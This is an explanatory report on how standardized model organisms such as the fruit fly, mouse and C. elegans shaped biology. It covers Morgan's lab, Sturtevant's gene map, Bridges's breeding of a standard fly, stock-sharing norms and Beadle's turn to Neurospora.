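# Standardized Model Organisms in Biology and How They Narrowed and Enabled Research

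## What makes an organism a standard research subject

A model organism is a species that many biologists study in depth because they expect much of what they find in it to hold for other species. Examples include the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the laboratory mouse and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and most people would include the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The official list kept by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, ended up with thirteen entries. *Model Organisms* (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts the total number of species at about nine million. Biologists study many other species in laboratories, but few have occupied thousands of people for decades. This report examines what biologists gained and lost by concentrating on so few.

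The four species just named differ greatly in size and generation time. *E. coli* is a rod about two thousandths of a millimeter long that divides roughly every twenty minutes in a rich broth. Molecular biologists learned from it much of what they know about how cells copy genes, read them and switch them on and off. *C. elegans* is a transparent worm one millimeter long that grows from egg to egg-laying adult in three or four days. Researchers use it mostly to study development and the nervous system. The fruit fly is about three millimeters long and produces a new generation in about ten days in a warm room. Geneticists have used it since the early twentieth century to work out the rules of inheritance. The mouse weighs twenty to thirty grams, takes about ten weeks per generation and is the most expensive of the four to study. Medical researchers accept the expense because it is the only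 mammal in the group.

### Genes, mutants and strains

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that affects some trait, usually by serving as the template for a protein. Geneticists worked with genes for decades before they knew genes were made of DNA; to them, a gene was whatever passed from parent to offspring as a unit. A mutant is an organism with a changed gene.

Geneticists use mutants to learn what a gene does. If a fly with one altered gene has white eyes and otherwise identical flies have red eyes, the unaltered gene has some part in making eyes red. This inference works only if the flies match in everything else. Two flies from an orchard differ in many genes, in what they ate and in how warm they were as larvae, so many things could have caused a difference between them.

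Researchers use strains and standardization to make results from different laboratories comparable. A strain is a named breeding line within a species or, for microbes, a named lineage. Standardization means reducing variation in the organisms and in how they are kept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Gail Davies's work on mutant mice. Davies points out that standardization covers both making animals genetically alike and making their cages, husbandry and operating procedures alike. A laboratory that standardizes only the genes may still fail to reproduce another laboratory's results.

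How much standardization a project needs depends on its question. *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) compares research on pigeons and frogs. Someone who studies how pigeons vary in behavior has little use for a standard pigeon. Physiologists who studied breathing in frogs needed animals of similar build and size, so that they could treat the lungs of many frogs as if they came from a single animal, but they did not need the frogs to be genetically uniform.

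Geneticists need the most uniformity. Ankeny and Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020) describes how researchers pick the features they want, such as a short life cycle, discard the strains that lack them, and keep crossing, cloning or modifying the rest until they have a stock that reproduces with as little variation as possible. They call this stock the "wild type", although it may have little in common with its relatives in the wild. The method has a drawback, since the variation that geneticists breed out as noise is often what evolutionary biologists want to explain.

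### Experimental organisms and Krogh organisms

Any organism used in research is an experimental organism, whether or not the researcher means it to represent other species. A platypus counts even if the biologist studying it only wants to learn about platypuses.

A Krogh organism is one that researchers choose because an unusual feature makes a particular problem easy to study. It is named after the Danish physiologist August Krogh. In *The Progress of Physiology* (1929), his address at the opening of the International Physiological Congress in Boston, Krogh said that for many problems "there will be some animal of choice or a few such animals" on which they can be studied most conveniently. Biologists now call this Krogh's principle. His example was a tortoise whose windpipe divides unusually high in the neck, which allowed his teacher Christian Bohr to measure the gas exchange of each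 lung separately.

A better-known case is the squid *Loligo*, which attracted physiologists because of the width of one of its axons, not because of any likeness to humans. An axon is the long fiber along which a nerve cell sends its signal. Most are far too thin to insert a wire into, but the squid has one that can reach about a millimeter across. Physiologists could thread an electrode inside it and apply the voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the voltage across the cell's membrane at a chosen value and records the current needed to do so. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley repeated this measurement at a series of voltages to get the data behind their mathematical model of the nerve impulse.

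*'Extreme' organisms and the problem of generalization* (Green, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) contrasts Krogh organisms with model organisms. Researchers seldom standardize a Krogh organism or build much infrastructure around it, and they leave open how widely the results will apply. Experiments on tortoises and frogs helped show that gases cross the lung by diffusion alone, without the tissue actively pumping them, and this turned out to be true of other species too. Results from the ball python were harder to generalize. The snake can shrink its intestine to a third of its size between meals and enlarge it again very quickly after feeding, and researchers hoped that studying this would help patients whose digestion fails after long starvation. But the snake does it by filling existing cells with fat droplets and emptying them again, whereas mammals have to grow new cells, so the mechanism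 seems to be peculiar to snakes. Green and colleagues do not count this as a failure of Krogh's principle, which they read as a rule of thumb for where to look, not a guarantee that the answer will generalize. That seems fair, though people who funded the work to help patients may still be disappointed.

Krogh wanted physiologists to study many species, although biologists often cite his principle to defend work on a single convenient one. In the same address he said that physiologists would solve the general problem of excretion only by studying excretory organs wherever they occur, and he urged them to ask zoologists for more animals. If everyone followed his advice, researchers would choose a different species for each problem. Convenience for a particular problem therefore cannot explain why people with quite different problems all settled on the same fly.

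### Scope and target

Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish an organism's representational scope from its representational target. The scope is the range of other species that researchers take it to represent, and the target is the phenomenon in those species that they use it to study.

In the late seventeenth century, the anatomist Marcello Malpighi examined the lungs of frogs, which are much simpler than those of mammals but have a comparable basic structure, especially in how they connect with the circulation of the blood. His target was respiration and his scope was mammals. He could have changed the target alone by using the same frogs to study how mammalian muscle contracts, or narrowed the scope alone by claiming his findings about lungs only for frogs and toads.

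Most experimental organisms are narrow in the range of species their findings apply to, the range of topics they are used to study, or both. Biologists use red-eared terrapins to study how turtles form their shells, and the findings may apply only to turtles. Dogs are good subjects for research on behavior and disease, but their large genomes and long generations make them poor subjects for genetics. A model organism, in the strict sense that Ankeny and Leonelli defend, is broad in both respects. Researchers use the same strain of *C. elegans* to study genes, development and nerves, and most of them expect their results to apply well beyond worms. They are sometimes right, as when researchers identified genes in the worm that regulate programmed cell death, the orderly process by which a body disposes of certain of its own cells, and others later found corresponding genes in humans.

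The ability to study many aspects of one organism together is probably the less obvious of the two advantages. When a geneticist's mutants, an anatomist's drawings and a physiologist's recordings all concern one strain, the results can be combined into a fuller account of a single animal. The squid's axon, the tortoise's lung and the pigeon breast muscle that Hans Krebs used to study how cells obtain energy were each excellent choices for their own problems, but findings from them cannot be combined this way because they come from different animals. Each new result on a standard organism also makes it more useful to the next researcher, who then has a reason to choose it that has little to do with its biology. Stock collections, shared databases and steady funding strengthen this effect.

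Breadth of scope rests on shared ancestry. Species that descend from a common ancestor have kept many of the same genes and processes, so a finding in one may hold in another. But biologists relied on this well before they could check it. In the early years of most of this work, Ankeny and Leonelli note, few people could spell out how the organism on the bench was related, gene by gene, to the ones it was supposed to stand for, because the sequencing that would have told them had not yet happened. They had a working assumption. It held up for cell death. On the other hand the fly and the worm both proved to be highly specialized animals, and many of their genes have diverged a long way in sequence from the mammalian counterparts. (Philosophers also disagree about whether an organism represents other species at all, or is only a well-chosen sample of living things.)

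Biologists often use the term "model organism" more loosely, and the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends it to any organism that represents some target, with a gradient from "minimal" to "complex" cases. This wider usage matches how scientists talk, but the strict one is more useful for understanding how research became concentrated, because it identifies the species around which people, money and knowledge accumulated. Even the strict category has unclear boundaries. Ankeny and Leonelli include *E. coli* among their key examples of model organisms, but they also suggest, while granting that the point is controversial, that it may be too simple to reveal much about more complex organisms.

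### How the term arose

Biologists used standard research organisms long before they called them "model organisms". Flies, rats and mice were all established in laboratories early in the twentieth century, and most researchers who used them were studying basic biological processes. Fly researchers at first compared *D. melanogaster* with its close relatives, and it came to represent distant species only with the rise of molecular biology from the 1950s. The rat took on that role earlier. Medical researchers already used it as a model of human disease in the nineteenth century, and in 1906 the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia produced standardized rats. The guinea pig was an early favorite, used in work on germs, vaccines and vitamin C, but it has long pregnancies and few young, and mice and rats displaced it as genetics grew in importance.

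Ankeny and Leonelli searched the scientific literature and found that the term "model organism" was still not in common use in the late 1980s. Genome sequencing made it common. In 1990 the US Departments of Health and Human Services and Energy issued a report on the first five years of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence all human DNA. Alongside humans, the report featured the bacterium *E. coli*, the budding yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, the fly *D. melanogaster*, the worm *C. elegans* and the mouse *Mus musculus*.

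The NIH made the category official with a list of model organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list had eight entries in 2000: mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, the frog *Xenopus*, *C. elegans*, the social amoeba *Dictyostelium* and budding yeast. Ankeny and Leonelli cite an NIH page of 1999 for the list, so it may have begun slightly earlier. The NIH added a plant, thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), in 2001, and by 2007 the chicken, the mold *Neurospora*, the water flea *Daphnia* and fission yeast had brought the total to thirteen. The NIH was choosing species useful to medicine, not applying a definition of a model organism. It never added *E. coli*, but it included *Xenopus*, whose generation time Ankeny and Leonelli put at nearly three years. By their own standard, that is almost too long for the genetics that model organism research requires.

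Official recognition brought status and money, so some biologists proposed new model organisms and others gave the name to species they had studied for decades. Laboratory manuals on "emerging" model organisms covered the honeybee, the bat, the yam, the tomato and the wallaby. Ankeny and Leonelli saw no good reason for the rush, since an experimental organism that answers a particular question well does not need to become a model organism. The biologist Alejandro Sánchez Alvarado has proposed dropping the terms "model" and "non-model" and calling them all research organisms.

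Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal computations, have borrowed the idea of a standard research subject from biology and applied it to language models. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models became two of their default subjects, small enough for many groups to analyze and familiar enough for those groups to compare findings.

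## How gene mapping turned the fruit fly into a standard organism

The fruit fly became a standard organism after Thomas Hunt Morgan, an embryologist at Columbia University in New York, had begun working with it. His students needed a uniform animal in order to map its chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus that carry the genes. Textbooks say Morgan chose the fly to study heredity because it breeds fast, leaves up to a thousand offspring and tolerates constant handling. The historian of science Robert Kohler disputes this account in *Lords of the Fly* (1994) and, more briefly, in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* (1999). He accepts that the fly had these advantages, but argues that Morgan took it up for another purpose and discovered them by accident.

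### From student projects to a flood of mutants

The entomologist Charles Woodworth seems to have been the first to breed *Drosophila melanogaster* in captivity, at Harvard. He recommended it to William Castle, who was studying heredity in rodents there. Critics might object that inbreeding had lowered the rodents' fertility, so Castle inbred flies as a control and found no such effect. Another entomologist, Frank Lutz, later introduced the fly to Morgan, who had little space and wanted something cheaper than mice.

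Kohler thinks biologists brought flies indoors mainly for student projects. Flies are abundant in gardens and orchards in the fall and stay active through the winter, when teachers needed live material. A student who killed a culture could replace it for almost nothing, whereas plants were seasonal and rodents were expensive and prone to epidemics. Biologists did not think much of the fly as a research animal, largely for the same reasons that it suited students.

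In Morgan's early fly projects, his students tried to cause mutations with chemicals, looked for the inheritance of acquired traits, and bred generations of flies in the dark to see whether they would lose their eyes, as cave animals do. None of these experiments worked. Morgan's own experiment drew on the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries's theory of evolution, in which species go through "mutating periods" when they vary far beyond their usual range. Morgan wanted to know whether intense selection could push a wild animal into such a period. In January 1910, after about two years, he complained to a colleague that he had nothing to show for it.

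Mutants began to appear in Morgan's bottles over the next few months. The most famous was a male with white eyes. When Morgan bred from it, white eyes reappeared among the male descendants in the ratios that Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance predicted. Males have one X chromosome and females have two, so a recessive gene on the X has a visible effect in any male that carries it but is usually masked in a female. Morgan had published an article against the chromosome theory of heredity that same year, but he now accepted that genes sit on particular chromosomes. When a dozen or so more mutants turned up, he stopped searching for mutating periods and soon stopped working on his other animals.

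Kohler then asks why the mutants appeared in that laboratory in the first half of 1910, when several others had flies. He attributes it mostly to the number of flies examined. Visible mutations appear in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand. At three per hundred thousand, an experiment on 500 flies has less than a 2 percent chance of producing one. Morgan's chemical experiments used hundreds of flies at most. His selection experiment was much larger, and for some of the breeding tests that followed he examined more than 100,000. Castle's experiments at Harvard were probably large enough too, but he only wanted to know how well inbred flies reproduced. To save time he counted pupae, the stage before the adult, so he never looked at the adult eyes and wings, where a mutation would have shown.

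Once Morgan had seen a few striking mutants, he also began to recognize others that he would earlier have put down to extreme but normal variation. Kohler concludes that the fly's fertility became an advantage only in very large experiments in which somebody inspected the adults. This part of his account seems persuasive, although the figures are rough and nobody can test what would have happened in 1910 with smaller experiments.

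### Working through the first map

At first, Morgan grouped his mutants by the organ affected and wrote a formula for each, listing the hereditary factors it had or lacked. This scheme became unworkable as the number of mutants grew, because each new eye color could force him to rewrite the formulas for all the others. Chromosome maps offered a solution.

Gene mapping depends on crossing over. When a female fly makes eggs, the two chromosomes of a pair line up and may exchange matching stretches. Suppose one of her X chromosomes carries the mutations for yellow body and white eyes and the other carries the normal versions of both genes. Most of her sons will be yellow with white eyes or normal in both respects. A yellow son with red eyes, or a normally colored one with white eyes, is called a recombinant and must have received a chromosome that crossed over between the two genes. Morgan suggested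 in 1911 that the farther apart two genes lie, the more often crossing over will separate them.

Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, realized that he could use recombination frequencies to determine the order of several genes at once. He took Morgan's data home and worked out an order that night. He published the result, with further crosses, in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913). For each pair of genes, he divided the number of recombinant offspring by the total counted and treated the percentage as a distance. The memoir *Alfred Henry Sturtevant* credits him with the unit of measurement, 1 percent of crossing over.

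Sturtevant used letters for his six factors. In modern names they are yellow body, white eyes, eosin eyes, vermilion eyes, miniature wings and rudimentary wings. He never saw white and eosin separate, so he gave them one position, here called "white". These are the main counts in his paper:

| Pair of genes | Recombinants | Flies counted | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow and white | 214 | 21,736 | 1.0 |
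| white and vermilion | 471 | 1,584 | 29.7 |
| yellow and vermilion | 1,464 | 4,551 | 32.2 |
| vermilion and miniature | 17 | 573 | 3.0 |
| white and miniature | 2,062 | 6,116 | 33.7 |
| vermilion and rudimentary | 109 | 405 | 26.9 |
| yellow and rudimentary | 260 | 693 | 37.5 |

If the genes lie in a line, short distances should add up to longer ones. The distances from yellow to white (1.0) and from white to vermilion (29.7) add up to 30.7, compared with 32.2 when yellow to vermilion is measured directly. The distances from white to vermilion and from vermilion to miniature add up to 32.7, compared with 33.7 measured directly. Both sums are within two units of the direct measurement, which is good agreement for counts of this size.

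The shorter distances do not add up to the distance measured across the whole map. The distances from yellow to white (1.0), white to vermilion (29.7) and vermilion to rudimentary (26.9) sum to 57.6, but when Sturtevant compared yellow and rudimentary directly, he found only 37.5 percent recombinants, about 20 units fewer.

Sturtevant's explanation was double crossing over. If a chromosome crosses over once between yellow and vermilion and again between vermilion and rudimentary, the second exchange undoes the first as far as the two end genes are concerned. They stay together, and an observer who looks only at body color and rudimentary wings will count the fly as if nothing had happened. An observer who also looks at the eyes will see both exchanges. Each double crossover therefore adds two to the sum of the short intervals and nothing to the long one:

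long distance = first interval + second interval − 2 × (percentage of double crossovers)

The two intervals, 30.7 and 26.9, add up to 57.6, but the distance measured directly was 37.5. Double crossovers would explain the whole gap if they occurred in about 10 of every 100 chromosomes. If exchanges in the two intervals happened independently, double crossovers would occur in 30.7 percent of 26.9 percent of chromosomes, or about 8 in 100, and the direct measurement would be about 41. Double crossovers therefore account for most of the gap. Chance could explain the rest, since percentages based on 405 and 693 flies each have an error of about two units.

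But exchanges are not quite independent. *Genetic Interference*, a review of later work on the subject, gives Sturtevant's figures for yellow, white and miniature. A crossover between yellow and white turned up in 1 of 69 eggs when there was none between white and miniature, but in only 1 of 441 when there was one. One crossover makes another nearby less likely, an effect that Hermann Muller, another of Morgan's students, named interference. Sturtevant judged it weaker over larger intervals, so it may not have prevented many of the double crossovers between yellow and rudimentary. It helps mappers over short distances, where double crossovers hardly occur and the percentages can be used almost without correction.

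Castle did not accept the explanation. Because the distances did not add up, he concluded that the genes do not lie in a line. Morgan, Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges, the fourth member of the original group, defended the linear arrangement in *The Spatial Relations of Genes* (1919). Castle cited them that November in *Are Genes Linear or Non-Linear in Arrangement?* (1919), so the question was still being debated in print six years after the first map.

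### The breeder reactor

Sturtevant's counts also show why mapping used so many flies. If two genes are one unit apart, a sample of 1,000 flies should contain 10 recombinants, give or take 3, so the estimated distance could easily be off by a third. Counting 21,736 flies, as Sturtevant did, reduced the error to about 7 percent. But at three visible mutations per hundred thousand flies, a count of that size has a roughly even chance of turning up a new mutant, which then has to be mapped with more crosses and more counting.

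Kohler compares this to a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that produces more fuel than it burns. The comparison holds only for mapping. When Morgan sorted mutants by organ, a new one upset the existing formulas but did not require a larger experiment. A map always has room for another gene, and each gene placed between two others improves it by dividing a long, unreliable interval into shorter ones, where fewer double crossovers go undetected. Mappers therefore wanted the extra mutants that other geneticists might have set aside.

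The researchers felt swamped. Morgan wrote in early 1911 that he should have prepared for a large campaign, "but who could have foreseen such a deluge". A year later he was "head over ears in my flies". Charles Metz, another fly geneticist, wrote ten years after Morgan's first letter that he would have to call for help if things kept piling up. Nobody had planned a research program of this size. Kohler argues that the bench work mostly drove the ideas, and that the fly geneticists took up mapping because they needed a way to organize their mutants.

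### Breeding out the wild fly

Sturtevant and Bridges began the systematic mapping project in May 1912 and soon found that wild flies were poorly suited to it. *Technology in scientific practice*, a historical study of Muller's work, describes the chromosomes of the first laboratory flies as full of existing mutations that appeared at random and upset theoretical predictions. The same cross also gave different results when flies of the same species came from different places, or were raised on different food or at different temperatures.

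A small amount of hidden variation can badly distort a genetic map. Suppose that two genes lie one unit apart and that a modifier, a gene elsewhere that alters the effect of another, hides one of the two mutations in one of every fifty flies that carry it. Of 1,000 flies, 10 are true recombinants. About 500 carry the mutation, so the modifier disguises about 10 of them, and nearly all of these look like recombinants too. This doubles the measured distance to about two units. A hidden lethal gene throws off the expected ratios by killing some of the offspring before anyone can count them.

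Some genetic variants change how often crossing over occurs. Sturtevant reported such cases in *Genetic Factors Affecting the Strength of Linkage in Drosophila* (1917) (linkage is the tendency of genes on one chromosome to be inherited together). Harold Plough published on the effect of temperature the same year. Geneticists later traced many of the genetic cases to inversions, which are reversed stretches of chromosome. A female with one inverted and one normal chromosome leaves few offspring with a single crossover inside the inverted stretch, so genes that are far apart seem close together.

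These effects would have annoyed any geneticist, but they posed a greater risk to mappers. Many biologists distrusted genes as a revival of the discredited hereditary particles of the nineteenth century. They also thought that Morgan's group had been wrong to give up embryology and evolution for the mechanics of chromosomes. If another laboratory could not reproduce a map, critics could say that the method worked only at Columbia.

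The group first tried correction factors, which did not help enough. Using a single kind of food and culture bottle and fixed procedures for crosses helped more, but the group solved the problem only by changing the fly. Bridges, who did most of this work over about ten years, bred out modifiers and lethals and combined pieces of chromosome from many stocks until he had flies whose crosses gave clean results. He also built mapping stocks with several visible mutations at known positions along one chromosome. Kohler calls the standard fly an instrument because it could be used to map genes. A geneticist with a new mutant could cross it to a mapping stock, see which known mutations it tended to separate from, and estimate its position.

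Bridges kept the chromosomes that behaved as Mendelian theory predicted, and geneticists then used them to do Mendelian genetics. If all the evidence for the theory had come from such flies, it would have been close to circular. But the first map was published before most of this cleanup, and molecular biology has since provided an independent check, since nobody in Morgan's day could have bred flies to match a DNA sequence. Hinson, Sangston and colleagues (2025), in *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster*, plotted an early X-chromosome map from Morgan's laboratory against the positions of the same genes in the sequenced DNA. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an r² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

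This result is also slightly at odds with Kohler's picture of a wildly variable animal. Hinson and colleagues suggest that the early maps were so good because the flies all came from much the same background, before separate laboratory strains existed. They infer this from the map and did not test it on flies of the period. A good fit along a whole chromosome can also hide local errors of a unit or two, the kind that worried Bridges. Early flies could well have been uniform enough for a good overall map but too variable for fine work.

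The same preprint gives a modern case of the problem that Bridges faced. The researchers wanted to find the gene that restored normal activity in a line of flies without brain dopamine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells. They let this line interbreed for fifteen generations with a closely related, sluggish one and looked for the stretch of chromosome that went with high activity. The narrowest stretch they could identify was about 3.5 million DNA letters, roughly five times as long as they had expected. The two lines' X chromosomes were nearly identical over most of their length but differed much more in five blocks, and crossovers were about three times as common in a near-identical stretch as in two of these blocks. Hinson and colleagues had crossed their flies to a standard laboratory stock to make them more uniform, but they suspect that other strains had contaminated that stock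 at some point in the previous decades. The size of the effect on crossovers is uncertain because the study counted few of them and found no direct precedent in flies, but the work suggests that a stock can lose its uniformity without anyone noticing.

### Who could ask for a fly, and what they owed

To become a standard, the fly had to be used outside Columbia. Kohler gives as much weight to how the group shared its flies as to how it built them. He calls its unwritten rules for sharing stocks, problems and credit a "moral economy", a phrase he took from the historian E. P. Thompson, who had used it for the sense of fairness behind food riots in eighteenth-century England.

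In the fly room everyone could use every stock, and the group discouraged people from reserving problems for themselves. Ideas came up in constant shoptalk, and anyone could use them. Credit went to the person who first made an idea work in an experiment, and authors did not have to acknowledge its source. This suited Sturtevant and Bridges, who worked steadily and published often. Muller, who was quick with ideas but liked large experiments that took years to prepare, came to believe that many of the group's best ideas had been his and that Morgan had devised the rule to deprive him of credit. Morgan, whom the group called "the Boss", left the choice of problems largely to his younger colleagues but kept control of the Carnegie Institution grant that paid for the work.

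The group applied similar rules to outsiders. Any qualified researcher could write and ask for a stock, and the group would mail it without charge. This included new mutants that nobody had yet described in print. Teachers who wanted flies for a class increasingly paid cash, since they had nothing to send back. A researcher could not normally pay and instead took on certain obligations:

- If someone later asked for one of the borrower's own stocks, the borrower had to send it.
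- Borrowers had to tell the lender what experiments they planned, above all if the two were working on similar problems.
- Borrowers had to ask the maker's permission before using certain special stocks, such as Bridges's mapping stocks. The maker was expected to agree.

A researcher could reserve a problem temporarily but could not own it. When the German geneticist Curt Stern asked the group to leave him a problem that both he and they had started working on, Sturtevant answered sharply that no one had copyright on any problem. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier used one of Bridges's special stocks without asking, fly workers wondered whether to trust him with more, but it turned out that he did not know the custom. The only real penalty was exclusion from the exchange, and Kohler found no case in which the group imposed it.

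Morgan began sharing fly stocks because his group had too much work. In 1911 and 1912 he offered biology teachers at small colleges the chance to earn a doctorate by taking on part of the fly work, and mailed them the stocks. In 1917 he told the president of the Carnegie Institution that the group could perhaps claim no special virtue for its openness, since "Drosophila is like the air we breathe". Kohler largely agrees, arguing that people with more good problems than they can handle lose little by giving some away, and gain allies who can confirm their results. He notes that researchers hunting for a single vitamin or hormone, where only the first to find it gets the reward, tended to be secretive.

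Abundance cannot fully explain this generosity, and Kohler does not claim that it does. American biologists of Morgan's generation already prized mutual aid, especially at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where Morgan's group took its flies every summer. The group also had no rival of comparable size for almost twenty-five years, so sharing carried little risk. The rule about disclosing plans favored the group, because Bridges and Sturtevant sent out far more stocks than they received and so would have heard about more planned experiments than anyone else.

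Publications helped spread both the flies and the methods for working with them. The group's textbook, *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*, had an appendix on how to breed *Drosophila*. By the 1930s the laboratory, which had moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), kept nearly six hundred stocks and employed a curator for them, and it could no longer tell everyone by private letter what was available. In 1934 Bridges and Milislav Demerec, a geneticist at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, started a newsletter, the *Drosophila Information Service*. It listed known mutants, the stocks each laboratory held, practical tips and the addresses of fly workers. Bridges and Demerec did not regard it as formal publication, and anyone who wanted to use a contributor's unpublished note in print was supposed to ask first. Later research communities set up their own sharing rules, some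 with the fly workers' example in mind.

### Where historians disagree with Kohler

Kohler's book still shapes how historians write about laboratory animals, and he looked back on it nearly three decades later in *Lords of the Fly Revisited* (2022). A review on the blog Disputed Science (2008) points out that a history of working practices can explain why fly geneticists chose certain problems and moved so fast, but not how they settled disputes over results. For example, Kohler can explain why Morgan's side had more flies and more allies in the quarrel with Castle over the linear map, but understanding how the quarrel was settled also requires knowing whether double crossovers accounted for the missing distance. The reviewer adds that Kohler sometimes gives material practices too much credit.

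Another objection is that he tells the story of the Boss and his boys. Kirk, in *Experimental Animal*, argues that histories of science have brought animals in while losing sight of class, gender and race. Shan (2022), in *'History will be kind to me'*, notes that historians are still reassessing women's role in genetics, and cites work by Michael Dietrich and Brandi Tambasco on the division of labor among fly workers. Women contributed directly to the standard fly. Lilian Vaughan Morgan, the Boss's wife, discovered a strain in which the two X chromosomes are joined, and it became one of the field's regular tools. An account of how fairly credit was shared ought to include the people who were seldom considered for it.

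Morgan's group had learned to treat each mutant fly as the visible sign of a change in one gene, because mapping required it. *Technology in scientific practice* argues that Muller carried this habit into his later work on X-rays and so looked mainly for changes in single genes, while scientists who irradiated other organisms approached the effects of radiation differently. Muller did show that X-rays cause mutations, and it is hard to say what he would have found with another animal. Other geneticists ran into the limits of the standard fly more directly, among them George Beadle, who wanted to know what genes do in the body, and Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wanted to study the natural variation that Bridges had spent ten years removing.

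## Why gene action and natural variation called for other organisms

Geneticists could use the standard fly and its map to locate a gene on a chromosome, but they learned much less about what genes do in a growing body or how much genes vary in the wild. Kohler ends *Lords of the Fly* with chapters on developmental and evolutionary genetics, the two fields that took up these questions. George Beadle, who wanted to study gene action, and Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wanted to study natural variation, both worked in Morgan's division at Caltech but did their best-known work on species other than *D. melanogaster*.

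### Transplanting eyes

Beadle had trained on corn and came to Caltech in 1931, where he studied crossing over in flies, partly with Sturtevant. A few years later Boris Ephrussi arrived from Paris with experience in growing and transplanting tissue. Beadle (1958) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora*, that the two men complained to each other that embryologists worked on species that were hard to study genetically, while few people had studied development in the species geneticists knew best. They decided to study development in the fly, and in 1935 went to Ephrussi's laboratory in Paris.

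A fly larva carries small pads of tissue, called imaginal discs, that develop into the adult's eyes, wings and legs. Beadle and Ephrussi could not get the discs to grow in culture, so they used fine glass pipettes to transplant an eye disc from one larva into the body cavity of another. An authority on fly development at the Sorbonne told them the prospects were terrible, but they persisted and one day found an adult with three eyes.

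Sturtevant's earlier work suggested which mutant to try. He had studied flies that were part female and part male because a cell in the early embryo had lost an X chromosome. Sometimes a small male patch included eye tissue whose only X carried the vermilion mutation. That tissue should have been bright red, but it usually had the normal color, as if some substance had seeped in from the normal tissue around it.

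Normal fly eyes contain a brown pigment and a bright red one. Vermilion and cinnabar mutants both lack the brown pigment, so they look alike. Beadle and Ephrussi moved eyes between these mutants and normal larvae:

| Eye taken from | Larva that received it | Color of the transplanted eye |
|---|---|---|
| vermilion | normal | normal |
| cinnabar | normal | normal |
| cinnabar | vermilion | bright red |
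| vermilion | cinnabar | normal |

The last two results puzzled them. If both mutants lacked the same substance, neither could supply it to the other, and both eyes should have stayed bright red. If the mutants lacked two unrelated substances, each host should have supplied what the transplanted eye was missing, and both eyes should have come out normal. Beadle and Ephrussi explained the mixed result by supposing that the fly makes one substance from the other:

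precursor → v⁺ substance → cn⁺ substance → brown pigment

The vermilion mutation blocks the production of v⁺ substance, and the cinnabar mutation blocks its conversion into cn⁺ substance. A cinnabar larva can still make v⁺ substance, which reaches a transplanted vermilion eye. That eye has a working cinnabar gene, so it can complete the remaining steps. A vermilion larva makes no v⁺ substance and therefore has no cn⁺ substance to give a cinnabar eye. Beadle and Ephrussi worked out the order of the two reactions without knowing what either substance was.

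Horowitz (1990), in *George Wells Beadle*, calls this a great advance because it suggested that biologists could break development down into a series of chemical reactions controlled by genes. That may be a little generous, since a fly can live well in the laboratory without brown eye pigment. *The Development of Eye Colors in Drosophila as Studied by Transplantation* (1937) more modestly describes eye color as a very small part of the whole network of developmental reactions. Eye color was convenient to study because geneticists understood its inheritance, chemists could presumably identify the pigments, and transplantation worked.

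### Five years on two substances

In 1937 Beadle moved to Stanford and hired Edward Tatum, a biochemist who had studied the nutrition of bacteria, to identify the two substances. Lederberg (1990), in *Edward Lawrie Tatum*, reports that Tatum's professors had recommended research on butter instead. Tatum's father worried that biochemists, microbiologists and geneticists would all disown someone who worked between their fields.

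The work was slow because Tatum had to extract a trace of an unknown chemical from fly larvae and could recognize it only by its effect on eye color. Ephrussi's laboratory reported that feeding vermilion flies tryptophan, a building block of proteins, could restore the brown pigment. Tatum could confirm this only in cultures that a bacterium had contaminated. He grew the bacterium separately and found that it converted tryptophan into v⁺ substance. He then crystallized the product, but a sugar molecule bound to the active compound further delayed its identification.

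Adolf Butenandt's group in Germany was the first to identify the v⁺ substance. Butenandt had noticed a Japanese report that dogs excrete kynurenine, which their bodies make from tryptophan. His group tested kynurenine for an effect on eye color and found that it acted as v⁺ substance. The cn⁺ substance turned out to be a close chemical relative. Lederberg thinks that seeing years of painstaking work overtaken so easily drove Beadle and Tatum to look for another organism.

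They also had little reason to expect better results from other fly mutants. Beadle and Ephrussi had tested all 26 eye-color genes then known, and only vermilion and cinnabar had responded clearly to transplantation. Horowitz adds that most other fly traits were hopelessly complex for a biochemist. Beadle and Tatum (1941) explain in *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora* that a geneticist who starts from known mutants can study only nonlethal traits, which tend to be inessential. The mutants also have to look different, and differences in shape usually result from too many reactions to disentangle.

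These limits suited geneticists mapping genes, who needed mutants that survived and could be recognized at a glance. The fly stocks had many of them.

### Starting from known nutrients

Beadle found the alternative while listening to Tatum lecture on comparative biochemistry. Microbes share most of their basic chemistry but differ in which nutrients they can make. Beadle reasoned that if genes cause these differences, a geneticist could start with a nutrient whose chemistry was already known and look for mutants that had lost the ability to make it, without having to isolate an unknown substance.

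This required an organism that geneticists could cross and that would grow on a medium of known composition. Beadle chose the red bread mold *Neurospora crassa*, which he had heard about as a student. The botanist Bernard Dodge had persuaded Morgan to take cultures of the mold to Caltech, insisting that it was "even better than Drosophila". Morgan's student Carl Lindegren had worked out much of its genetics there, with advice from the fly geneticists Bridges and Sturtevant. Tatum soon found that the mold needed only sugar, salts and the vitamin biotin. Beadle later said that he and Tatum could not have done the experiment a year earlier, because nobody could supply enough biotin.

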